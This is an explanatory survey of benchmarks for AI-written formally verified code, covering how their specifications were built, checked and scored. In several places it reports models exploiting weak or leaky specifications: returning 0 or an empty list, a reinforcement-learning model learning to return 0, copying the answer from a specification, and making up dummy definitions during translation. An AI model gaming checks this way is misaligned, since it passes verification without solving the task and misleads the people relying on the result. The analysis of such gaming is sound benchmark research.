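| Source | Original material | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, test half | Python puzzles | 677 | 536 | 676 |
| NumPy documentation | functions on arrays of numbers | 661 | 639 | 662 |
| DafnyBench | verified Dafny programs | 443 | 440 | 440 |
| VerifiedCogen | verified Rust programs | 172 | 172 | 172 |
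| HumanEval and CLEVER | short Python exercises | 162 | 161 | 161 |
| VERINA | Lean problems | 157 | 156 | 189 |
| BigNum | arithmetic on large numbers | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| FVAPPS | Python puzzles with Lean theorems | – | – | 4,006 |
| Total | | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |

Where a source already had verified programs, the team deleted the code and proofs and kept the specifications. For the APPS puzzles and the NumPy documentation, language models wrote formal specifications from the descriptions.

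The team wrote BigNum itself. It consists of 13 functions that cryptographic software often uses, for numbers stored as lists of bits. The specification for addition is, in simplified notation,

```
valid(result)   and   value(result) = value(v1) + value(v2)
```

`valid` means that every entry in a list is 0 or 1, and `value` gives the integer the list represents, with the lowest bit first. The list [1, 1] represents 3 and [1] represents 1, so [0, 0, 1], which represents 4, is a correct sum. The team turned the 13 functions into 62 tasks by varying which helper functions came with each one.

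### FVAPPS

The largest source is FVAPPS, which Dougherty and Mehta generated from the training half of APPS with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model first wrote property-based tests in Python for each puzzle and then rewrote them as Lean theorems without proofs. Lean accepted the theorems as well formed for 4,715 puzzles, with a median of four theorems each. For 2,089 of these puzzles, the model also wrote a Lean solution that passed some unit tests. A random testing tool then searched for inputs on which these solutions would violate the theorems, and found none for 1,083 puzzles.

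These checks can remove false theorems, but they can't reveal a missing one. One puzzle concerns a crooked election. Each voter has a price, and will also vote for free once a certain number of other people have been won over. The program must find the lowest total cost of winning every vote. FVAPPS gives four theorems about it, which say roughly this:

```
solve(n, voters) ≥ 0
solve(n, voters) ≤ the sum of all the prices
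if every voter's threshold is 0, then solve(n, voters) = 0
solve(1, [(0, 5)]) = 0
```

The last line describes a single voter with a threshold of 0 and a price of 5. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies all four theorems, because none of them requires the amount to be enough to win the election. A volunteer spent ten hours on this puzzle and wrote a real algorithm, but didn't finish any of the proofs.

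In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 121 of 406 FVAPPS theorems (30%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 74 (18%). Many of the proofs were of obvious facts, such as that a natural number is not negative. Dougherty and Mehta classified a selection of the proofs by hand and found only nine of Claude's and five of Gemini's nontrivial.

### Translating specifications

To translate a specification, a script splits the source file into labelled parts, such as the definitions, the specification and the place for the code. A language model rewrites the parts in the target language, with a placeholder instead of an implementation. The target verifier then checks the file. If it finds errors, the model receives them along with its earlier attempts and tries again, up to a fixed limit. This takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to translate a program or a proof. According to Bursuc and colleagues,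 translating the 172 VerifiedCogen tasks from Verus to Lean took 1.1 million tokens and succeeded 99.4% of the time.

That success rate is weak evidence that the translations are accurate. The placeholder is a command such as `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept any postcondition. The check therefore detects syntax and type errors, but not changes in meaning.

In one APPS task, the precondition describes a grid given as text. It relies on functions that split the text into lines and convert digits to numbers, but the Dafny version never defines them. When the model translated the task into Verus, it made up definitions in which the function that splits the text always returns the word "dummy" and the test for valid input is always true.

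Even an accurate translation can reproduce a flaw in the original specification. A Lean task about convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, specifies only the length of the result, and the Verus version has the same flaw.

The team tried to catch such problems by having a language model compare each translation with its original, and by reading a random sample. A script also gave each task a quality score, but the team kept tasks with low scores. The final set includes all 440 Verus tasks translated from DafnyBench, although 150 of them have problems with ghost types, which Verus allows only in specifications and proofs.

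The translations also come without solutions, so some of them may be impossible to satisfy. The forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes an extension that avoids this problem by including a verified solution for each specification. It consists of 26 of the Dafny specifications, translated into SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada.

### What the number counts

Bursuc and colleagues published the 1,636 specifications that failed their checks separately, for researchers who want to repair them. The remaining 10,868 include 4,006 FVAPPS problems in Lean. The other 6,862 are mostly one set of problems repeated in three languages. Adding up each source's largest count in any one language gives 2,367 problems, or slightly more if different problems failed the checks in different languages. With FVAPPS included, the benchmark has about 6,400 distinct problems.

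The team's similarity search marked about 23% of the Dafny tasks as near-duplicates, a share calculated from the team's figures for each source. For example, two of the APPS tasks both require counting the multiples of a number between two bounds.

The paper's abstract describes 6,174 of the specifications as "new unseen problems", but this figure includes translations, such as the Dafny version of a VERINA problem. Only about 1,400 problems, from the test half of APPS, NumPy and BigNum, had no formal specification in any of the earlier collections.

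The paper also says that the largest earlier benchmarks of this kind had fewer than 1,000 examples. Its table lists FVAPPS with 4,715, but under "vibe coding", which means generating code from ordinary language without a proof. That label fits FVAPPS poorly, because its tasks require proofs of formal theorems. They also include a description, but the paper's definition of a vericoding task allows one. The new benchmark, which includes FVAPPS, is 16 times as large as DafnyBench but only 2.7 times as large as FVAPPS.

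### One function per task

Most of the tasks ask for exactly one function, and Bursuc and colleagues say they are typically solvable in under 100 lines. The tasks are this small because a programming puzzle has one answer to compute, library documentation describes functions one at a time, and the team split up DafnyBench's longer files.

Some FVAPPS tasks are exceptions. One requires two operations on a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest or largest element. One operation inserts an element, and the other removes, or pops, the top element. The model must prove that popping all the elements produces a sorted list. The proof has to show that the two operations work together, because even a correct pop can return the wrong element if insertion leaves the heap in the wrong order.

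### Scores in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models. Each had five attempts per task, or ten on BigNum. The last column gives the share of tasks that at least one model solved.

| Tasks | Best single model | Any of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean, without FVAPPS | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |
| FVAPPS | GPT-5, 38.0% | 41.8% |

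The abstract's rounded figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are results for all nine models together, with up to 45 attempts on most tasks.

The Lean figure excludes FVAPPS, more than a third of the benchmark, because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. Including it would raise the figure to about 36%. The team didn't run the FVAPPS unit tests in this experiment, so a program that always returned 0 would have passed the election task. Breen and colleagues likewise found that verification and runtime tests measure different aspects of generated code.

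Scores, counted as the share of tasks that at least one model solved, varied a lot by source. In Dafny, the models solved 95.9% of the VerifiedCogen tasks but 48.4% of the BigNum tasks. In Lean, they solved 7.6% of the main set of NumPy tasks. The specifications for the NumPy tasks use a Lean feature that was new at the time, so the models had probably seen few examples of it.

Longer solutions were more likely to fail, and specification length was the weakest predictor of success that the team examined. A short specification can describe a hard problem, and a long one may consist mostly of helper definitions that the model doesn't have to implement. The team compares the effect of solution length to human programming, where more code means more chances for error. But a long solution may instead be a result of the problem's difficulty, since a model that cannot finish a proof tends to add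 lemmas and assertions.

Adding ordinary-language descriptions to the VERINA tasks did not help. The share of tasks solved by at least one model fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. In these experiments the models could usually write an implementation but then failed to prove it correct, and a description of the problem is little help with a proof.

### How many of the specifications are wrong

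To check the successes, Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen solutions for each language and source, about 120 in total. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. About a quarter of the successes were therefore on tasks that differed from the intended ones.

Some of the faults came from the original benchmarks. In a task from CLEVER, the function should sort a list and remove repeated elements. The specification requires the result to be sorted, and requires that

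```
x ∈ result   exactly when   x ∈ input and x occurs once in result
```

The empty list meets this condition for every input. No `x` is in the list or occurs in it once, so both sides are always false. One of the models found this solution.

The estimate of one in four is rough because the sample was small and the estimate gives the 62 BigNum tasks the same weight as the 677 from APPS. Weak specifications are also easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among the successes than in the whole benchmark, but translations that are impossible to satisfy never appear among the successes.

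A stricter filter removed about half of the Dafny tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trained a small Qwen model on Dafny tasks from APPS, with a reward whenever Dafny accepted its answer and a little credit for code that merely compiled. The model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But some tasks were trivial. One about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least zero, and the model learned to return 0. Other specifications contained the answer in a helper function.

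This first experiment used 883 tasks. That is the number of APPS specifications in Dafny before the compilation and quality checks, so the experiment probably included 206 that had failed them. For each of the 2,334 Dafny tasks that had passed the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the difficulty, the faithfulness to the description, and how much of the solution the task revealed. Only 1,149 met the required standard, including 196 of the 677 from APPS. The filter also removed tasks that were too easy, so not all of the other 1,185 are faulty. Repeating the training on the filtered tasks gave a best held-out reward of 0.247.

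### AlgoVeri: the same contract in three languages

Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap between 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean does not necessarily show that Lean is much harder for language models, because the tasks differ between languages. They give the longest increasing subsequence as an example. The problem is to find the largest number of elements of a list that we can keep, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. For [3, 1, 2] the answer is 2, because we can keep 1 and 2.

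In the vericoding benchmark, the Dafny and Verus specifications for this problem only require

```
0 ≤ result ≤ length of the list
```

A program that always returns 0 satisfies the Dafny specification. The Lean version requires the result to be the length of the longest increasing subsequence. Both files define the same helper function for the larger of two integers, so they probably come from one source, and translation probably lost the real postcondition in the Dafny version.

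Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to make the comparison fair. Its 77 problems include red-black trees, shortest paths and maximum flow, and formal methods experts wrote the matching specifications by hand. For the longest increasing subsequence, every version requires that some increasing subsequence has the returned length and that none is longer.

For some of the hardest problems, the team also used Lean to prove that each clause of the specification can be satisfied, and that removing any clause would allow an unintended result. For example, a sorting specification would accept any sorted list if it did not require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. The first check is done one clause at a time, so it would not detect two clauses that contradict each other.

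The next table gives some of the scores. The first number in each cell is the percentage of programs that the verifier accepted. The second is the percentage left after a language model rejected those that involved cheating or used the wrong algorithm.

| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 rounds | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 rounds | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
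| GPT-5 mini | 15 rounds | 41.6 / 30.5 | 7.8 / 6.5 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 runs of 15 rounds | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |

Dafny is still the easiest language when the specifications match, so its advantage in the vericoding results did not come only from weak translations. Whether Verus or Lean comes second depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash did much better in Verus than in Lean, GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in both after the second check, and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better in Lean. With only 77 problems, though, the difference between 7.8% and 11.7% is three problems.

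The errors differed by language too. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash soon fixed its syntax errors and spent the later rounds on the logic of the proof, and its success rate almost tripled over the 15 rounds. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist.

Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks inflated the vericoding scores, and they contrast the earlier Dafny result of 82% with Gemini's 40.3% on AlgoVeri. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the 82% combines nine models and counts everything that Dafny accepted. The best single model scored 67.5%, and by the same count Gemini scored 55.8% on AlgoVeri. Gemini scored lower despite being a newer model and having three times as many rounds, so AlgoVeri does appear to be harder, but by less than the gap between 82% and 40.3% suggests.

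Matching specifications make it possible to compare languages, but they take expert labour, which is why there are only 77. They can also be awkward to use. To keep the three versions equivalent, the team avoided recursive definitions in its dynamic programming specifications, even though such definitions often suit proofs by induction in Lean. Translation by language model produces far more tasks on a wider range of subjects, which may matter more than an exact match for training a model. But scores in different languages can't be compared, and some of the solved tasks specify the wrong problem.

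AlgoVeri's small size has also left it little room for progress. In May 2026, the system in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) solved 65 of the 77 problems in Dafny, or 84%. The paper compares this with 31 for Gemini 3 Flash, which counts only the programs that also passed the second check. The fairer comparison is with the 43 Gemini programs that Dafny accepted, because the 65 also counts every program that Dafny accepted.

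## VeriContest and AEGIS, built from programming-contest problems

Contest and interview problems lack formal specifications, so VeriContest and AEGIS use language models to write most of them. Human experts reviewed all of VeriContest's 1,006 problems, which are in Rust with Verus specifications. AEGIS has 11,533 specifications in Lean, which an automatic prover tries to prove or refute in place of human review.

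### How experts checked VeriContest

Four experts in Verus and formal methods, each with at least five years of experience in computer science, wrote the first 91 problems by hand. For each problem they wrote a specification, then the code, then the proof. They submitted the code to LeetCode or the contest site Codeforces, where an online judge ran it on hidden tests.

In the second phase, a coding agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex added 915 problems, using lemmas and proof templates from the first 91 as a guide. The agent had 20 minutes to verify a solution to each problem. If it failed, a human expert gave it advice or finished the proof by hand. The team discarded any problem that was still unverified after another 20 minutes.

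At least two of six experts then reviewed each problem, which took about seven minutes on average. Each reviewer voted to accept or revise the problem and gave a written reason, and a third reviewer compared the votes. The problem entered the benchmark with two votes to accept and went back for correction with two votes to revise. If the votes differed, the reviewers discussed the problem until they agreed. Every revised problem went through review again.

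One disagreement concerned a LeetCode problem about burgers. A large burger takes four slices of tomato, a small one takes two, and both take one slice of cheese. Given `t` slices of tomato and `c` of cheese, the program must return the numbers of large and small burgers that use up everything, or an empty list if that is impossible. The original specification included this condition:

```
result has two entries   ⇒   t is even and 2c ≤ t ≤ 4c
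```

The condition restricts only results with two entries, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met the specification. The reviewers replaced "implies" with "if and only if", which rules out an empty list whenever a solution exists.

The team later tested the postconditions on wrong outputs, many of them produced by mutants (copies of a correct program with a small deliberate error). A tool called Post2Exe converted 854 of the 1,006 postconditions into runnable programs, and 60 of these accepted a wrong output. For example, the postcondition for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list accepted −9 and −8. Experts checked the other 152 postconditions by hand and found 13 more that were too weak.

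In total, 132 specifications (13.1%) needed correction. The second-phase review found 45 of them, the postcondition checks found 73, and a separate review of the preconditions found 14. The 73 weak postconditions had already passed the earlier review, so experts probably miss many weak specifications in a seven-minute reading. *VeriContest* acknowledges that some errors may remain.

### Expert labour as a limit on size

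DafnyBench was small partly because people had published little verified code. VeriContest did not depend on such code, but it needed a lot of skilled labour. The team does not report the total hours, so the table below estimates them. For the 91 handwritten problems, the estimate uses the 4.4 hours per program that the dafny-synthesis team needed.

| Work | Calculation | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
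| Writing the first 91 problems | 91 × 4.4 hours | 400 |
| Reviewing the 915 agent-built problems | 915 × 7 minutes | 107 |
| Helping with the 354 problems that failed verification | 354 × 20 minutes | 118 |
| Helping with the 915 agent-built problems | 915 × 0 to 20 minutes | 0 to 305 |
| Total | | 625 to 930 |

This is roughly four to five months of full-time work for one expert. The largest item is also the least certain, and its figure of 4.4 hours is probably too low because contest problems are harder than the short exercises in dafny-synthesis. If the seven minutes of review is per reviewer, not for both together, the total rises by 107 hours. The estimate also leaves out building the tools, correcting the 132 specifications and checking the 152 postconditions by hand.

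The agent saved much of this labour. Each problem it added took between 15 and 35 minutes of expert time, including time spent on failures. The team still ran out of budget after screening 548 of the 6,062 eligible Codeforces problems and keeping 284. If the rest were similar, they would have added about 2,900 problems.

### One problem's path through AEGIS

AEGIS avoids this labour by having language models write the code, specifications and proofs. Ganguly and colleagues describe the process for a LeetCode problem about XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever they differ. The program must take the XOR of every subset of a list and add up the results. For the list [1, 3], the subsets have XORs of 0, 1, 3 and 2, so the answer is 6.

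A coding agent first wrote a 19-line solution in safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out memory errors. A list of `n` elements has `2ⁿ` subsets, but the program avoids going through them by using a shortcut:

```
answer = (bitwise OR of all the elements) × 2ⁿ⁻¹
```

The bitwise OR has a 1 wherever at least one element does. The shortcut works because, for any bit that is 1 in some element `x`, each subset without `x` can be paired with the same subset plus `x`. Adding `x` flips that bit in the XOR, so the bit is 1 for exactly one subset in each pair, and so for half of all subsets. For [1, 3], the OR is 3 and the answer is 3 × 2, or 6.

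Aeneas, which translates safe Rust into Lean, turned the program into 83 lines of Lean. The translation makes explicit every way the program could fail. An addition or multiplication returns either a number or an error, because a 64-bit integer can overflow. Each loop becomes one function that performs a single pass and another that repeats it.

The Rust program then had to pass its reference tests, and the Lean version had to give the same outputs on the same inputs. Of the 2,356 problems the team attempted, 2,045 (86.8%) passed every stage up to this point.

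A specification agent read the problem and the Lean program and wrote theorem statements about the program. For the XOR problem, one of them says roughly this:

```
if the list has 1 to 12 elements, each between 1 and 20,
then the program returns successfully, and
its result is the sum of the XORs of all the sublists
```

The statement doesn't mention the shortcut, so it describes the answer without revealing the algorithm. The agent wrote 11,533 candidate statements, about 5.6 per program. It deliberately made some of them false, for example by leaving out a precondition.

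Finally, the team's prover, EasyProver, tried to prove the statement or its negation without changing the statement. EasyProver runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model as an agent that can hand lemmas to other agents, each with its own copy of the project. For the XOR problem, it first proved the shortcut correct for natural numbers, then showed that the 64-bit operations give the same results. This second step relies on the preconditions, which keep the OR below 32 and the power of two at or below 2,048, so the product cannot overflow. The proof added 391 lines to the file, about 20 times the length of the Rust program.

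### What the AEGIS proofs establish

The team tested EasyProver on a sample of 2,000 statements that were meant to be true, after removing those that random testing had already refuted. EasyProver proved 1,054 of them (52.7%) and refuted none. It ran out of time on 943 and did not attempt the other three. An unresolved statement may be true but hard to prove, or it may be false.

The theorem about XOR covers everything the problem requires, but many of the others cover much less. In another task, the program must sort the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem specifies only that the program returns a list of the same length as its input, so a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. In a third task, the program performs a merge sort, and the theorem specifies only that it returns successfully when given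 between 1 and 50,000 numbers.

Even proving that a function returns successfully can be hard, because the proof must rule out overflow, out-of-range indexing and endless loops. The merge sort has eight loops and computes expressions such as `left + 2 * width` before comparing them with the list's length, so a proof must show that none of these expressions overflows. EasyProver did not finish this proof within its 30-minute limit.

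EasyProver proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. The 52.7% figure therefore depends on the mix of statements and is not the share of programs that EasyProver proved fully correct.

In these tasks the prover writes only the proof, so it cannot exploit a weak statement by writing a trivial program. But if the specification agent left out a requirement, neither the proof nor the reference tests can reveal the omission. Reviewing all 11,533 statements would take about 1,350 hours at VeriContest's rate of seven minutes each. The proof is also about the Lean translation, and the evidence that the translation behaves like the original Rust comes from tests.

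Weak statements could do more harm in training. Ganguly and colleagues propose rewarding the specification agent when a statement meant to be true is provable. They filter out trivial claims, but the reward would still favour easy theorems over complete ones.

### Why both benchmarks test single functions

The tools are part of the reason. AEGIS accepts only problems that ask for one pure function (one whose output depends only on its input and which changes nothing else). Its inputs and outputs must be simple data such as numbers, strings, lists or trees. Each type has to work in the Rust tests, in the translation by Aeneas and in Lean, and the pipeline must be able to write the same value in Rust and Lean. One unsupported feature at any stage therefore excludes a problem. The team left out hash tables, closures (functions that capture variables from the code around them) and any problem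 whose solution is a class or keeps state between calls.

That last exclusion removed the contest problems most like ordinary software. Such a problem might require a cache with one operation to store a value and another to retrieve it. Its specification would have to describe how each call affects later ones, and the proof would have to show that the operations preserve a shared invariant.

Verus imposed similar limits on VeriContest. The agent excluded 2,294 of the 3,654 problems it screened. Of the excluded problems, 1,019 needed features that Verus does not support, such as floating-point arithmetic, and 897 needed complex data structures such as priority queues. Most of the 354 later failures involved either complex data structures or proofs that a greedy or dynamic programming algorithm finds the best answer. Hard problems made up 23.7% of the LeetCode problems before screening but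 8.4% of those in the benchmark.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked around some of these limits in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They used a modified version of Aeneas to translate every VeriContest problem into Lean, but first had to rewrite the code or specification of 27 problems. Two of the programs used hash tables, which the team replaced with plain lists with the same contents. A proof about either rewritten program doesn't cover the original's hash table.

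Better tools would allow more data structures, but most contest problems would still require only one function. Contest problems suit benchmark builders because one function needs one specification and the site's judge can check the code. Solutions can include helper functions, and the longest in VeriContest has 334 lines, but the median is 33. Contest problems seldom require a programmer to work with existing modules or keep several public functions consistent.

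### Saturation of VERINA and other benchmarks

Contest-style tasks are also becoming too easy for the best provers. In 2025, o3 proved 4.9% of Ye and colleagues' 189 VERINA tasks in one attempt. By October 2026, EasyProver had resolved all 189 by proof or refutation. A refutation counts as resolving a task because it shows that the benchmark's own program does not meet the specification.

The following month, *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported almost the same result with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model anyone can download, without extra training for proofs. The system proved 188 of the tasks and refuted the remaining one, whose specification lacks a precondition. Each task cost about $0.06 on average, including failed attempts. The same system solved all 77 of AlgoVeri's code-and-proof tasks in Lean.

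Harmonic's 96.8% on VERINA in 2025 came from 160 proofs and 23 refutations. The newer system needed only one refutation, so someone had probably corrected many of the faulty specifications by then.

VeriContest's proof-only task was difficult for models for only a few months. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score, with 13.95% on the first attempt. On 200 problems from the current version of the benchmark, it reached 48.5% after ten rounds of repair. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems that they derived from 1,007 VeriContest problems. (The benchmark's developers have since reorganised the collection, which now has 1,006 problems.) The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. About 140 of the translated specifications were not checked individually, so a few may differ from the originals.

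These were Lean proofs, and the agents could revise them using Lean's error messages. Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Verus, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs were already public, so the model might have seen them during training. This is less of a concern for the Lean results, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems.

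AEGIS still has unresolved statements, although its programs went through the same translator as VeriContest's. Its 30-minute limit probably explains only part of the difference in results, because nine in ten of the VeriContest theorems took Claude Opus 5.5 less than nine minutes. The choice of problems may matter more, because VeriContest contains only programs that an agent or expert had already verified, while AEGIS includes programs that nobody had verified. The two teams also used different models, and some of the unresolved AEGIS statements may be false.

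None of these results required a model to write the specification. On the current version of VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for 57.2% of the problems and completed 6.8% of the end-to-end tasks, with one attempt at each. In one end-to-end task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write code to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Its code was correct and Verus accepted its proof, but it failed the task because its postcondition required only that the result have two entries.

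## CLEVER and specifications that give away the program

A weak specification lets a wrong program pass. A specification can also spoil a task by containing the right program. For the maximum of a list, the postcondition could be

```
m = foldl max (head xs) xs
```

For a non-empty list, this accepts the same answer as the earlier version, which required `m` to be in the list and no element to exceed it. But a model can copy the right-hand side as its implementation, and the proof then takes one step because both sides of the equation are the same expression. The model doesn't need the lemma about folds from any starting value.

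The fold returns the largest element because of that lemma, but this postcondition doesn't require a proof of it. A reader who wants to confirm that the result is the maximum must therefore inspect the fold and judge whether it computes the maximum.

A specification like this, which contains an algorithm for the answer, is a *restating specification*. Many papers call this problem leakage. A high score on such tasks may show only that a model can copy the algorithm.

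### Two programs from Clover

An appendix to *DafnyBench* prints two Clover programs as examples. The shorter one triples a number:

```
method Triple(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 3*x
{
  r := x*3;
}
```

The other, `UpdateElements`, adds 3 to one element of an array and sets another to 516. Its postcondition lists the same two changes and requires every other element to keep its old value.

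DafnyBench supplies the implementation, so a model has no need to copy one from the specification. But both programs verify without hints, so the proof-only task requires no work. If a model had to write both the code and the proof, it could turn the postconditions into assignments almost word for word.

A much better specification of `Triple` is hard to imagine, because "three times x" is already the plainest description of the result. With operations this small, the problem is more the choice of task than the specification.

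### How CLEVER hides the computation

The team behind *CLEVER* tried to remove such shortcuts from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. It wrote Lean specifications by hand for 161 of them and aimed to make every one "non-computable", meaning that Lean cannot find the answer by evaluating the specification. The paper illustrates the idea with the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Here is a computable specification, in simplified notation:

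```
if n = 0:  result = 0
if n = 1:  result = 1
if n ≥ 2:  result = implementation(n − 2) + implementation(n − 1)
```

Removing "result =" from each line leaves a working recursive program. The non-computable version instead gives three rules for a relation between a position and a number:

```
fib(0, 0)
fib(1, 1)
if fib(n, a) and fib(n + 1, b), then fib(n + 2, a + b)
```

The postcondition is `fib(n, result)`. Lean cannot evaluate a relation to get a number, so a proof has to derive this fact from the rules. For instance, the third rule gives `fib(2, 1)` from the first two facts, and then `fib(3, 2)` from `fib(1, 1)` and `fib(2, 1)`.

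Another example asks whether a list `q` is a palindrome whose sum is at most `w`. The computable specification is

```
result  exactly when  q is a palindrome and sum(q) ≤ w
```

GPT-4o copied the right-hand side as its program, and the proof needed only unfolding and simplification. The team then split the condition into four implications:

```
result  ⇒  q is a palindrome
result  ⇒  sum(q) ≤ w
q is not a palindrome  ⇒  not result
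sum(q) > w  ⇒  not result
```

This time GPT-4o wrote a program that compared the list with its reverse, and its proof failed. The paper presents this as evidence that the new form requires reasoning. But the last two implications repeat the first two in reverse, and none of the four requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies them all. The rewriting made copying less obvious but weakened the specification.

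### What the rewriting cost

Writing a specification took 25 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 15. For 161 problems, that comes to about 107 hours. Some of the harder specifications took more than an hour each.

One of these concerned arithmetic expressions stored as lists of symbols, such as 2 + 3 × 4 − 5. The Python solution can pass the whole expression to the built-in function `eval`, which Lean lacks. The team defined relations that give an expression a value if it splits at an operator into two parts that have values. As printed in the paper, these relations allow a split at any operator, so they accept both the correct answer, 9, and −5, which comes from (2 + 3) × (4 − 5). Sosso and colleagues later found errors in many of the benchmark's specifications.

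CLEVER leaves out MD5, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, because a specification can't state the correct fingerprint without giving the steps that compute it. It also leaves out two other problems because Lean could not express their flexible Python types.

A problem at the opposite extreme asks for the `n`th Fibonacci number that is also prime. Its specification is easy to state without an algorithm. A program can search for the number, but in 2025 nobody had proved that there are infinitely many such primes, so the team could not prove that the search always ends. The team wrote correctness proofs, each 10 to 225 lines long, for only a small random sample of the benchmark, so it could not be sure that every task was solvable.

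### One problem in 161

CLEVER is an end-to-end benchmark. A model must prove that its own specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification and that its program meets that reference. Models had ten minutes per problem for all of this.

In May 2025, the team tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and also gave two of them a proof-search agent called COPRA. No combination solved more than one problem, and it was always number 53, adding two integers. The reference specification for that problem is

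```
result − x − y = 0
```

The subtraction is meant to hide the answer, but moving two terms to the other side of the equation recovers it. So the only problem that any system solved has a specification that nearly contains the program.

The proofs of equivalence were the hardest part. The best system proved 3 specifications equivalent to their references, whereas Claude 3.7 with COPRA proved 14 programs correct. Models also rarely managed both on the same problem. The paper reports no scores for computable versions of the 161 problems, so the result of 1 in 161 does not measure how much the rewriting added to the difficulty.

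### WybeCoder's objection

Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, argue that restating specifications are common in VERINA and that CLEVER's remedy is incomplete. Their VERINA example asks how many numbers in an array are below a threshold. The postcondition is, in simplified notation,

```
result − count = 0   and   count − result = 0
```

where `count` is a fold that goes through the array and adds 1 for each number below the threshold. The subtraction resembles CLEVER's disguise for addition, and it did not work here either. In one of the team's experiments, a model returned the fold.

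The paper does not report how many of VERINA's 189 tasks have this fault. Whether a model can copy also depends on the set-up, because the reference specification is optional in the template that Ye and colleagues give a model for writing code.

Gloeckle and colleagues also question what Harmonic's 96.8% on VERINA shows about progress in writing code. That score was for proof-only tasks, which supply the program, so copying code from the specification could not have raised it. Some proofs could still have been easy because the specification used the same fold as the program.

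They object to CLEVER's Fibonacci relation because each of its three rules corresponds to one line of the recursive function, so a model can still read the program off the specification. The proof is no longer a single step, but it is a short induction in which every line of the program matches a rule.

The recursive program is also very slow, because it computes the same numbers over and over. For `n = 40` it makes about 331 million calls. A loop that keeps only the latest two numbers, `a` and `b`, takes 40 steps, and its proof needs an invariant:

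```
fib(i, a)   and   fib(i + 1, b)
```

Whether Lean can evaluate a specification is therefore a poor guide to whether the specification gives away the program. Lean cannot evaluate the Fibonacci relation, yet the relation contains the recursion. A computer can easily check a proposed list maximum against the original postcondition, but the postcondition contains no method for finding one. A model could write a slow program that tests every element of the list against the postcondition, but it would still have to prove that some element passes.

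### Allowing the specification and requiring a loop

Gloeckle and colleagues keep the specifications that give away the program, but restrict the program instead. Their system, WybeCoder, writes code in Velvet, a language inside Lean for imperative programs, which work by changing variables step by step. An automatic solver attempts the proof obligations, and a language model proves in Lean the ones the solver can't.

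Any work that takes longer on a larger input must happen in an explicit loop. The program may do arithmetic, compare values and look up a single element, but it may not call a fold, a sorting function or a recursive helper that goes through the data. Invariants and other code that exists only for the proof are exempt. A language model judges whether each program follows these rules.

The earlier loop for the list maximum, with its counter `i` and variable `best`, follows these rules. The postcondition could still be the fold, and the invariant would be

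```
best = foldl max (head xs) (the first i elements of xs)
```

The proof must show that one pass of the loop has the same effect as one more step of the fold. This takes work, but the specification still helps a lot. The fold already describes the steps the loop performs, and replacing the whole list in the postcondition with its first `i` elements gives the invariant. The rule therefore prevents a one-step proof but doesn't require the model to discover an algorithm.

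With GPT-5, a multi-agent version of WybeCoder solved 75.1% of VERINA before the team added the judge and 51.9% afterwards, a drop of about 44 tasks. Specifications that restate the program account for only part of the drop. Velvet programs can call any Lean function, so models also wrapped functional solutions in a thin imperative shell on tasks whose specifications contained no algorithm.

| System | Tasks | Score |
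|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 with COPRA, 2025 | CLEVER, program and proof | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 with WybeCoder, 2026 | VERINA in Velvet | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with WybeCoder, 2026 | VERINA in Velvet | 74.1% |
| GPT-5 with WybeCoder, 2026 | CLEVER in Velvet | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with WybeCoder, 2026 | CLEVER in Velvet | 62.1% |

The WybeCoder scores in the table come from up to 16 attempts of 32 turns each. The VERINA figures include proofs that no program can meet a specification. Claude Opus 4.5 proved this for 12 tasks, so it verified programs for about 128 of the 189, or 68%. The CLEVER figures are for writing code and a proof from a supplied specification, so they are not comparable with the end-to-end result of 1 in 161. Even the 8.7% is only a rough baseline, because the WybeCoder team corrected some impossible specifications when translating the benchmark and used far more computing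 time.

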